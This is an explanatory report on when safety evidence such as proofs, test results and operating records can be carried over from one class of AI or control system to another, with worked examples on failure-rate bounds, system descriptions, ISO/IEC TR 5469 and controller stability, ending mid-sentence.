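# Whether safety evidence transfers across different classes of AI system

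## What safety evidence is and why it is cited for other systems

Safety evidence is any result offered to support a claim that a system will not cause a stated harm. It may be a mathematical proof, a set of tests, a record of past operation or an expert's finding. The evidence always comes from a particular system (the source system) working under particular conditions, but people often cite it for a different one (the target system). This use is called transfer. Transfer matters in artificial intelligence because "AI" covers systems that compute their outputs in quite different ways, so a result that holds for one may hold only partly, or not at all, for another.

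A chemical plant might have automatic controllers that have kept temperatures and pressures within limits for twenty years without a failure. If their supplier then offered the plant a language model, a program that produces text, to read the alarms and decide how to respond, its sales team might cite those twenty years as a reason to trust the new product. The plant, supplier and hazard would be the same, but the old controllers calculate valve positions from a fixed formula, while the language model would compose responses to situations that no formula covers.

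The example is invented, though similar products exist. Honeywell (2026), a maker of industrial control systems, introduced its Experion Cognition platform after a demonstration at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The company describes it as a combination of "decades of process automation expertise" with AI models that act on the operator's behalf. Honeywell does not offer a failure-free record as proof that the product is safe. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that the small language models run apart from the core control layer and turn written procedures into work instructions ahead of time, because such models can hallucinate (produce false statements). Process experts verify each situation before operators can use it. The company's experience helps, since engineers who know how plants go wrong write better procedures and checks, but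 it does not replace trials of the language model itself.

Researchers working on the same application are cautious about it. Language models can query plant documentation, call tools and write control code, but according to *From Detection to Action* (2026), these abilities "do not yet amount to deployable fault handling in safety-critical process plants". In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the model only proposes recovery actions, and a separate validator checks every proposal before any equipment moves.

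A new system has no operating record, and building one can take years, so its supporters cite the closest record available. This is sometimes legitimate. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) counts the past failure behaviour of similar software as evidence an assessor can use. But past success also makes people more confident than they should be. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents and finds complacency in all of them. Before the Mars Climate Orbiter entered the atmosphere too low in 1999, thirty years of good navigation had led people to believe that "orbiting Mars is routine". The office in charge of the Titan rocket considered the rocket's software mature, with no history of problems, and halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. A wrong constant in that software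 then put a military satellite into a useless orbit.

Engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 launcher in Ariane 5 and left in functions that the new rocket did not need. On Ariane 5's maiden flight in 1996, an unexpected input value made the main computer and its backup shut down, as their designers intended, and the launcher broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Safety evidence is therefore not guaranteed to transfer even between systems of the same class, meaning systems that compute their outputs in the same general way. Specialists disagree about how much a difference in class should count against transfer. Whether or not the classes match, a comparison needs to cover each system's task, environment, authority to act and ways of failing.

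### Safety and reliability

"Twenty years without a failure" is a statement about reliability. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* as the probability that something meets its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. A failure is the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. She defines safety as freedom from accidents, where an accident is any event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

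A chemical plant that consistently makes its product but releases toxic material into its surroundings is reliable and unsafe. A machine that stops at the slightest sign of a problem is unreliable, though it may be quite safe if stopping does no harm. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

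A system can also cause harm when every part works as required. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander most likely crashed because its software mistook a false signal from the leg sensors for a touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. On this account, the software shut down the engines at a height of 40 metres, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so each would have passed a reliability test, however long.

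Evidence of reliability therefore supports a safety claim only if someone also shows that meeting the system's requirements will keep people from harm. The requirements for the chemical plant's old controllers cover things like valve positions, but not what happens when an operator acts on fluent but mistaken advice.

### Claims, assumptions and safety cases

A claim is the exact statement that evidence is meant to support, including its conditions and any numbers. "The controller is safe" is too vague to test. "When the pressure in this vessel exceeds its limit, the shutdown function fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions" is a claim that evidence could support or refute. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but the evidence does not establish, such as that the pressure sensor reads correctly. When transfer goes wrong, it is usually because an assumption was true of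 the source system and nobody checked it again for the target.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form as a top claim, smaller claims beneath it, evidence at the bottom, and an argument at each step for why the lower level supports the upper one. The paper adds that the traditional form relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An owner who builds on another company's language model may have none of these, since the supplier can update the model without the owner's consent.

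*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how a safety case was used in licensing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The original claim was that the software in the primary protection system would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted this weaker claim for the software based on the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. Representative tests of the software supported it directly only after licensing. The dispute mostly changed the claim. The weaker claim also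 depended on the backup, so the same software with the same test results might not be good enough for a plant without one.

### Six classes of system

A deterministic controller computes a command, such as a valve position, from sensor readings and a target value. It follows a fixed rule that engineers wrote, so the same inputs and stored state always produce the same command.

A constraint-based planner takes a description of the current state, a goal, the available actions and the rules that no plan may break. It searches combinations of actions, discards those that violate a rule, and returns a plan or reports that it found none.

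A classifier takes in a record, such as a patient's pulse and blood tests, and returns a category or a probability for each category. Its rule comes from a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs fit past examples with known answers.

A vision model takes in the pixels of an image and outputs labels, outlines or distances that describe what the image contains and where. Most vision models are neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic whose weights are learned in training. Rain, glare and dirt on the lens all change the input.

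A distributed coordination algorithm runs on several computers at once. The computers exchange messages until they agree on a decision, such as which of two warehouse robots crosses a junction first. Each computer follows fixed rules about votes and waiting times, and none has a complete view of the others.

A generative language model takes in text and returns text. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits.

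### Kinds of evidence

Proof can establish more than any other kind of safety evidence. Given a mathematical model of a system and a stated property, a proof shows that the property holds for every input and every sequence of events that the model allows, including those that no tester would think of. The proof covers only that model and that property. Even a flawless proof that the Mars Polar Lander's software met its written requirements would not have prevented the crash.

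In systematic testing, people choose test cases according to a plan, such as one for each requirement or enough to run every line of code. This is a good way to expose design faults, but at best it shows that the system handles the chosen cases. It doesn't yield a failure rate, because testers give rare and common situations the same attention. Testing comes close to proof when there are so few possible inputs that testers can try them all, but Bishop and colleagues consider such cases very rare.

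Random testing draws its cases from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations a system encounters in use. A system that handles routine cases 98% of the time and emergencies 2% of the time should be tested on the same mix. At best, the test gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence.

An operating record can support the same kind of limit, using data from a real environment. It covers only the conditions that occurred and the harms that someone recorded. It also needs a sensible count of opportunities to fail. Some researchers have called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that almost any organisation would meet this standard, because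 one can imagine a catastrophe in every second of most hazardous work. They would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

Adversarial testers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Finding one such input shows that the failure exists. An unsuccessful search shows only that these testers found no failures with the time and access they had. Adversarial testing doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because testers choose inputs that might cause trouble.

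In expert review, specialists examine a design, its code or its hazard analysis. Review can catch problems that no test was designed to find, such as a missing requirement, and every assumption in a safety case needs this kind of judgement. But at Sizewell B, qualified people disagreed about the same material, which suggests that review alone can give only limited support to a numerical claim.

### The zero-failure bound

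Random tests and operating records often contain no failures, but the failure rate may still be above zero. The zero-failure bound is the upper limit on that rate supported by the number of failure-free trials.

A program that always treats the same input in the same way can still have a failure rate. Bishop and colleagues explain that such a program will fail whenever certain circumstances recur exactly, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise. The operational profile describes the uncertainty about when they will arise.

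Let p be the probability that the system fails on one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p. If the n trials are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Quality engineers call this the rule of three. Jose (2017), in *Rules of Three and Five*, applies it to 30 samples without a defect and gets a limit of 3/30, or 10% (the exact formula gives 9.5%). With 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.000998, just under 1 in 1,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires more trials, and Bishop and colleagues put the number for the same claim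 at 4,602 demands without failure.

The 95% is a property of the method. If the true rate were above the limit, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty. An assessor who wants to say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit must also state what she believed about the rate before the trials.

The limit shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so some claims would take too many trials to support. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement of one failure in a billion hours for certain flight-critical aircraft systems. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Many records also contain fewer relevant trials than their length suggests. Twenty years of plant operation is about 175,000 hours, but if the pressure rose dangerously only 40 times, the record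 contains 40 trials of the response to dangerous pressure. The limit for that response is about 7%.

The bound assumes that trials are representative and independent, and that failures can be recognised reliably. Trials are representative if each situation is as likely to occur in them as in use. If testers run 3,000 trials but leave out plant start-up, which makes up 2% of real demands, all the trials could be clean even though the system fails at every start-up. It would then fail on 1 in 50 real demands. Transferring the evidence makes the assumption of representative trials less secure even when the software is unchanged, because a new site or use brings a new operational profile.

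Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next. Salako and Zhao give reasons to doubt that they are. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead an automated car into a series of consecutive mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state so that more follow. Repeated tests can also fail to be independent. Someone who runs 100 scenarios 30 times each on a deterministic controller, from the same starting state, has 3,000 passes but only 100 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.1%. Salako and Zhao also find that in some circumstances a spotless record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. A system whose successes and failures come in streaks would also be expected to produce long runs without a failure.

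Engineers call the means of recognising a failure an oracle, and the calculation assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If it catches only half, 3,000 trials with no detected failure support only a rate below 1 in 500. For the old controllers in the chemical plant, a gauge can detect many of the failures because it shows whether the pressure stayed within its limits. A language model's advice often has no settled right answer to compare it with, which Lee and colleagues count among the distinctive problems of AI systems, and a bad recommendation can read as well as a good one.

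## How to describe a system by task, environment, authority and failures

A four-part description records what a system must do, the conditions it works in, what it can change without anyone stopping it, and how it goes wrong. An assessor who wants to transfer evidence writes one description of the source system and one of the target, then compares them part by part. The assessor should write the source description first, from records of the original tests or operation, because starting with the target will tend to lead them to describe the source in terms that make the two look alike.

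Each description covers one function of one version of a system, in one place, on a stated date. A car that detects pedestrians and also parks itself needs two descriptions. "Unknown" is a valid entry, and often the most useful one, because it marks what someone has to find out before the evidence can count.

### Task

The task field should define a correct output precisely enough for someone to mark an output right or wrong. It should also state whether there is a complete specification, one that defines the acceptable outputs for every input the system may receive, and who or what can recognise a wrong output, and how soon.

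A task that is hard to specify may still be easy to check. Nobody can fully specify which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, but a person who looks at the image can usually tell whether it shows one. A summary of a long contract has no complete specification either, and a lawyer may need as long to check it as to write it.

An oracle is a way to tell whether a system's output is correct. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines it only in terms of tests, but a system's description should also say whether one exists during use. People can label the pedestrians in a set of test images, but a car on the road has no such labels, so its owner can't infer from a good test result how many misses anyone would notice later.

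A common mistake is to describe the task by what the developers scored instead of what the users need. ISO and IEC give the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which can score very well by following people with its sensors while missing critical events elsewhere. Another mistake is to accept a vague specification. ISO and IEC warn that vagueness undermines even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification.

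The OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems in 2022. Its headings are people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output, and it names general tasks such as recognition and forecasting. The framework helps governments compare policies, but a sepsis alert and a sales forecast can both go under "forecasting", and that label doesn't specify what a wrong output would be. The framework also grades how far a system acts without people, but it has no heading for the ways a system fails.

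### Environment

The environment field should list conditions and how often each occurs. It should cover physical conditions, kinds of input, the people and machines the system deals with, and anyone who might want it to fail. Some conditions matter mainly in combination, and their separate frequencies don't determine how often they occur together. If 30% of a car's driving is at night and 10% is in rain, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of its driving.

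Automated driving already has a format for listing a system's operating conditions. SAE International, an engineering body, defines an operational design domain (or operating domain) as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on the same idea. It requires engineers to document the domain and demonstrate that the vehicle stays inside it, according to *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article in Embedded Computing Design. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers should derive safety requirements from sources including shortcomings they discover in operation and a definition of the possible inputs.

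An operating domain specifies the conditions a system is meant to operate in, but normally not how often each condition arises. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in good conditions and 1 in 100 on rainy nights. It would miss about 6 in 10,000 overall in a city where rainy nights account for 5% of encounters with pedestrians, and about 31 in 10,000 in a city where they account for 30%. The second city's miss rate is about five times the first's, even though the detector and its operating domain are the same.

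Environments also change after someone has described them. ISO and IEC distinguish data drift, in which the inputs move away from those used in training, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. Their example of concept drift is a system using a distance sensor to judge whether a worker is far enough from a machine. If the owner speeds up the machine, the worker needs more room, so the same sensor reading may no longer mean the worker is safe. The environment field should therefore list the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new sensor or a new admissions policy.

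Assessors often copy the description of the environment from the design documents, which describe where the system was meant to work. Measurements from the site are better. If nobody has measured how often a condition occurs, the entry for its frequency should be "unknown", even when the list of conditions is long.

### Authority

The authority field depends on what happens if everyone who could intervene does nothing. If nothing happens, the system advises. If its action goes ahead after a delay or an unanswered prompt, the system acts unless vetoed. If its action takes effect before anyone could respond, the system acts alone, even if the manual calls it an assistant.

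A veto is of little use if the person who holds it lacks the time or information to use it. Human supervision can even add risk. ISO and IEC give the example of an automated car that is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice and takes over.

The field should also record speed, reach and reversibility. Speed is the time between an output and its effect, which should be compared with the time a person would take to notice and respond. Reach is how much one output can affect, from one patient to every account in a bank. Reversibility is how hard it is to undo the effect. Undoing it may be easy for a draft email but impossible for a sent one.

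A description of a system's authority should record what the system can do, but people often record what they intend it to do. For a language-model agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a job), the assessor should list every account, password and tool that the harness makes available, then consider what the agent could do by combining them. For example, an agent that can read private files and send email can disclose those files, even if nobody intended it to.

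The existing scales mostly measure how work is divided between person and machine. SAE's scale for vehicles runs from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, at level 3 the system drives but may need a person to take over, and at level 4 it needs nobody to take over within its operating domain. A shuttle at 20 km/h and a lorry at 90 km/h can both be level 4, so the level does not determine how much damage a wrong decision could do, or how quickly.

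Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. This separation is useful for judging whether safety evidence transfers, because an owner can quickly give an agent more authority without changing the model. But an agent that books meetings can have the same level as one that moves money. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measurements that could supplement a level, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it.

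### Failures

The failures field lists the ways the system can go wrong, how each would be detected, and what harm each would cause. It should include harms that can occur even when every part meets its requirements, as probably happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

A silent failure looks like normal operation, so people don't get a chance to respond. A monitor can detect some of these failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for cars that would detect when an AI component has failed and trigger a safe state. If a system has a monitor, its description should include the proportion of failures that the monitor catches.

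Random failures come from causes such as worn parts. A systematic failure has a definite cause, usually in the design, and returns whenever that cause recurs. Repairing the unit or replacing it with an identical one won't remove the failure; only a change to the design or procedures will. ISO and IEC note that safety engineers concentrated on random hardware failures until software took over safety functions, and then had to turn to systematic ones. A trained model's errors are mostly systematic, even when they look random.

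The claimed failure rate of a system with redundant copies can change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the copies fail independently. If two controllers each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, both fail together on 1 in 1,000,000. If a tenth of each controller's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together on about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Ariane 5's main and backup computers failed from such a shared cause. Using different models may not solve the problem, because, as ISO and IEC point out, inputs designed to fool one trained model often fool models with a different structure.

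How often accidental failures happen depends on the environment, whereas a provoked failure happens because someone looks for an input that causes it. The zero-failure bound applies only to accidental failures, since an attacker can send the same bad input every time. ISO and IEC separate attacks that break the software, such as an overflow, from inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally. Established security standards cover attacks that break the software, but ISO and IEC consider existing practice insufficient for inputs that make the model compute the wrong answer.

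*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) gives engineers a detailed vocabulary for describing how systems fail. It separates a fault (the cause) from an error (a wrong internal state) and a failure (a departure from correct service). It classifies faults by eight properties, including whether they arise in development or in use and whether someone causes them maliciously. It classifies failures by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the system signals them, whether they look the same to all users, and how serious the consequences are.

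The taxonomy covers almost everything the field needs, but an assessor must supply frequencies from data. It is also harder to apply to a neural network than to conventional software. An engineer can trace a wrong command to a line of code, but when a network misses a pedestrian, there may be no cause more specific than its millions of trained parameters. In such cases, it is better to describe the failure and the conditions in which it occurs than to guess at the fault.

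### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 comes closer than the other schemes to a combined description, because it sorts systems by both technology and use. ISO/IEC published it in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function protects against a specific hazardous event by keeping equipment in a safe state or returning it to one. In this field, harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. That definition would usually exclude a leak of private data, so an assessor of an agent may need a wider one.

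TR 5469 has six usage levels:

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is part of a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically. It might run diagnostics, for example.
- B1: engineers use the AI only while developing the safety-related system, and the function they develop can make decisions automatically.
- B2: engineers use the AI only during development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically.
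- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two sufficiently and controlled the AI's behaviour.

Level C can be easy to underestimate. ISO and IEC give the example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The chemical plant's shutdown function faced 40 dangerous rises in pressure in twenty years, or two a year. If it fails on 1 in 1,000 of them, an accident should happen about once in 500 years. If a language model gave operators bad advice that tripled the number of pressure rises, an accident should happen about once in 167 years, even though the shutdown function was unchanged and all the evidence for it remained true.

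Technology Classes I, II and III are unrelated to the six classes of system. A technology's class depends on whether engineers have accepted methods for showing that it has the properties it needs. The existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For Class III, engineers cannot identify methods to cover what the standards leave out.

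A single component can have parts in several of these classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. ISO and IEC attribute this difference to the parameters, the numbers that hold most of what a model has learned. Engineers can set the parameters of a simple linear formula by hand and review them like any other design decision. They may also be able to analyse learned parameters afterwards, and the result can then count as Class I. The parameters of a large network are often too complex for this. Evidence about the libraries can therefore carry over to a new model that runs on them, but it doesn't cover the new model's parameters.

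The report combines the two scales in a table. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology needs an "appropriate set of requirements" at levels A1 to C, which engineers have to work out for each use. For Class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set of properties and methods when they published the report. At level D, all three classes can follow existing standards. This is also the only level at which the table allows the AI to continue learning in use.

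So a technology that nobody knows how to assure can still be acceptable in the right use. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which is about a system meant to help operators see where leaked gas is spreading, points to level D for this reason. But the claim that a system belongs at level D needs its own evidence. If operators look at a screen before deciding whether to evacuate, a wrong picture could delay them, and it would be hard to argue that the screen has no effect on safety.

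TR 5469 has some gaps as a tool for judging transfer. Its usage levels leave out speed, reach and reversibility. It discusses environments and attacks at length as factors to consider, but its table doesn't classify systems by them, so two systems in very different environments can occupy the same cell. The line between Class II and Class III depends on which methods an assessor considers adequate, and ISO and IEC present the table as an example. A technical report also contains no binding requirements, so a supplier who claims "compliance with TR 5469" hasn't shown much.

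Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, and a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The work began as a single document, but ISO/IEC marked that project as deleted in May 2024, and the work now has three parts. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a planned document. It gives 26 February 2025 as the start date for both Part 1 and Part 2, which contains guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development, so nobody can yet offer conformity with it as evidence.

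### Six example descriptions

The table below briefly describes six typical systems, one from each class. A real description would name the version and site, and give numbers where these entries use words. Sepsis, which appears in the table, is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The flight-control function stops an aircraft's nose from rising too far, and the agent answers customers' emails and issues refunds.

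| System | Task | Environment | Authority | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control function | Complete specification; engineers can compare each command with the correct one | Known range of speeds, heights and weights; rare sensor faults | Acts alone in a fraction of a second on one aircraft; recovery needs enough height | A false sensor reading can produce a plausible wrong command; every aircraft of the type shares any design error |
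| Rover's activity scheduler | Complete rules on time, power and temperature; a program can check a plan against them | Terrain, dust and cold; little data on frequencies | Acts alone between contacts with Earth; a lost day is recoverable, a dead battery may not be | Finding no plan is obvious; a wrong estimate of power use stays silent until the battery runs low |
| Hospital sepsis alert | No complete specification; doctors' later diagnoses serve as the oracle, and doctors may disagree | One hospital's patients and testing habits; frequencies come from its records and vary by season | Advises a nurse about one patient at a time | Missed cases are silent; nurses notice many false alarms; all wards share the same systematic errors |
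| Car's pedestrian detector | No complete specification; people can label recorded images, but not during the drive | Streets, light and weather; frequencies of rare combinations unknown | Triggers braking within a fraction of a second; a collision is irreversible | Misses are silent and systematic; the whole fleet shares them; altered images or objects can provoke them |
| Replicated database | Complete specification for agreement between copies; a program can compare them | Delayed messages and crashed computers; frequencies vary with load | Acts alone in milliseconds for every application that uses it; backups reverse some damage | Crashes are noticed and often independent; conflicting records can be silent; all copies share software bugs |
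| Language-model agent | No complete specification; accounts software can check the amount of a refund, but not whether the customer deserved it | Anything that customers write, including attacks; the supplier may change the model | Acts alone within the limits of its accounts and tools; nobody can recall a sent email | Plausible wrong actions are silent; all copies share them; instructions hidden in an email can provoke them |

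The sepsis alert and the pedestrian detector both learn from examples, and their task entries look similar. Their authority entries differ greatly because a nurse decides whether to act on the alert, while the detector can trigger the brakes without anyone's approval.

### Changing only the sepsis alert's authority

Suppose the software, patients and alert threshold stay the same, but the hospital now lets an alert trigger its standard order for antibiotics and fluids instead of sending a nurse to the bedside.

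Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The alert identifies 16 of them and gives false alarms for 49 of the other 980. When the alert only advised, nurses dismissed 45 of the 49 false alarms, so 4 patients received treatment they did not need. With the new authority, if nobody cancelled the orders, all 49 would receive it, about twelve times as many, even though the alert's error rates are the same. The change could also help some patients, because nurses sometimes dismiss correct alerts and the automatic order would start treatment anyway.

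The measured error rates and the tests of the software's calculations are still valid, but they are no longer enough, because the hospital accepted a false alarm rate of 5% when a false alarm took a nurse a few minutes. An average across all patients is also too coarse for the new claim. The hospital would need separate results for patients whom the standard treatment could hurt, such as those with an allergy to the antibiotic or a weak heart that extra fluid could overload. Small software faults also need another look, because a fault that used to send a nurse a duplicate message could now duplicate an order, which might give the patient a second dose.

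The operating record loses the most value. If the hospital has had 2,000 alerts and no false alarm has led to harm, the zero-failure upper limit on harm from a false alarm appears to be 0.15% per alert. But at the rates above, only about 123 alerts led to needless treatment, because nurses stopped the other false alarms. The upper limit on harm per needless treatment is 3/123, or about 2.4%. Even this figure is doubtful, because the nurses let through the false alarms that seemed most plausible, and those patients may differ from the patients the nurses protected.

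Under TR 5469, the change moves the alert from level A2 to A1 if the alert counts as part of a safety-related system. For a Class II model, the table has the same entry at both levels, "appropriate set of requirements", so the hospital still has to work out what those requirements are.

The hospital also has to find out how much authority the alert actually has. If a pharmacist reviews every order and a nurse gives the drug, the system acts unless someone vetoes the order. The earlier record of nurses dismissing alerts is weak evidence that this veto will work, because those nurses had seen the patient and were deciding whether to start treatment. A pharmacist who receives a completed order has to find a reason to stop it, probably without seeing the patient. The hospital would need to measure how often pharmacists catch the mistakes.

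## Deterministic controllers: proofs, coverage tests and operating hours

Most deterministic controllers use feedback. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and issues a command that depends on the difference. It repeats this many times a second in an aircraft and perhaps once a minute in a slow chemical process. If its commands are too strong, too weak or too late, the difference can grow with each step instead of shrinking.

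### A stability proof

A controller is stable if it brings the quantity back to its target after a disturbance. Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Let x(k) be the number of degrees above the target temperature at step k, and u(k) the change that the heating and cooling equipment makes before the next step. The reactor follows the equation

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k).

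Without control, u is zero and the deviation grows by 20% at every step. The controller's rule is u(k) = −0.7x(k), so it cools the reactor when the temperature is too high and heats it when the temperature is too low. Putting the rule into the equation gives

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x(k) = 0.5x(k).

The deviation halves at each step, so 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. For larger systems, engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the system's state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system must approach the target. In this example, V = x² is a Lyapunov function that falls to a quarter of its value at each step, which proves that the system approaches the target from every starting temperature.

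Suppose a new catalyst makes the reaction speed up faster, raising the true coefficient to 1.8. With the same controller, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k). V rises by 21% at each step, and a deviation of 8 degrees grows past 20 degrees after ten steps. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a coefficient of 1.2, which is false for this reactor.

The same algebra determines which other reactors the controller would suit. V shrinks if the coefficient minus 0.7 lies between −1 and 1, so the controller is stable for any constant coefficient between −0.3 and 1.7. To transfer the proof, an assessor needs a measurement of the new reactor's coefficient. A measurement of 1.5 ± 0.1 is good enough, but 1.6 ± 0.2 is not, because the coefficient could be as high as 1.8.

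Besides the coefficient, the equation assumes that the equipment can deliver whatever cooling the rule requires. If it can remove at most 1 degree per step, the controller can't recover from a deviation of 5 degrees or more. A deviation of 6 degrees, for example, becomes 7.2 − 1 = 6.2 at the next step and keeps growing. Sensor readings that arrive two steps late also make the system unstable, even with the original coefficient of 1.2. An engineer who compared only the coefficients of two reactors would miss a weaker pump or a slower sensor.

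Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers of physical systems use a safety margin to allow for differences between the formal description and the real product. The gap between 1.2 and 1.7 is such a margin. It is much harder to give software a margin, because a slightly larger number can make a program go from a correct answer to a complete failure, whereas a slightly heavier load usually bends a beam only slightly more. A proof about the controller's equation therefore needs separate evidence about the code that implements it.

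### Coverage testing

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has run. Engineers usually write the tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. Statement coverage is complete when every statement has run. Decision coverage also requires every branching decision to have come out both true and false.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. A condition is a single true-or-false item within a decision, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. Suppose a program should open a relief valve if the pressure is high and the vent is closed, or if an operator presses a button. Four tests are enough:

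| Test | Pressure high | Vent closed | Button pressed | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 1 and 3 only in the vent, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The outcome changes in each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full decision coverage, but a program that ignored both the vent and the button would pass them.

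Even full MC/DC leaves a lot untested. A line that adds two 16-bit numbers has more than four billion possible pairs of inputs, and one pair is enough to cover it. Coverage can't reveal missing code either. If the programmer forgot the button, the code has no condition for it, and tests 1 to 3 give full coverage. Only a test written from the requirement for a button would expose the mistake, and that test won't exist if the requirement is missing too. Coverage also doesn't measure the timing of events, and some faults appear only when two events happen close together.

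When the same code moves to a new machine, its coverage figure remains true, but the test values came from the old machine. The figure also can't be converted into a failure rate. DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software when Rushby wrote *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), required decision coverage for Level B software and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for Level A software, which could contribute to a catastrophe. Rushby associates Level B with a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour and Level A with 10⁻⁹. He asks how MC/DC could account for a hundredfold improvement when its test cases don't follow the mix of situations in real operation.

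### Why testing can't demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹

The target of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. In Rushby's example, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each of ten subsystems has ten possible catastrophic failures, each of the 100 failures can occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine.

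Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics can't close this gap, because tests simply don't provide enough information. They assume that failures occur at a constant unknown rate, and that the assessor begins with no opinion about it. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

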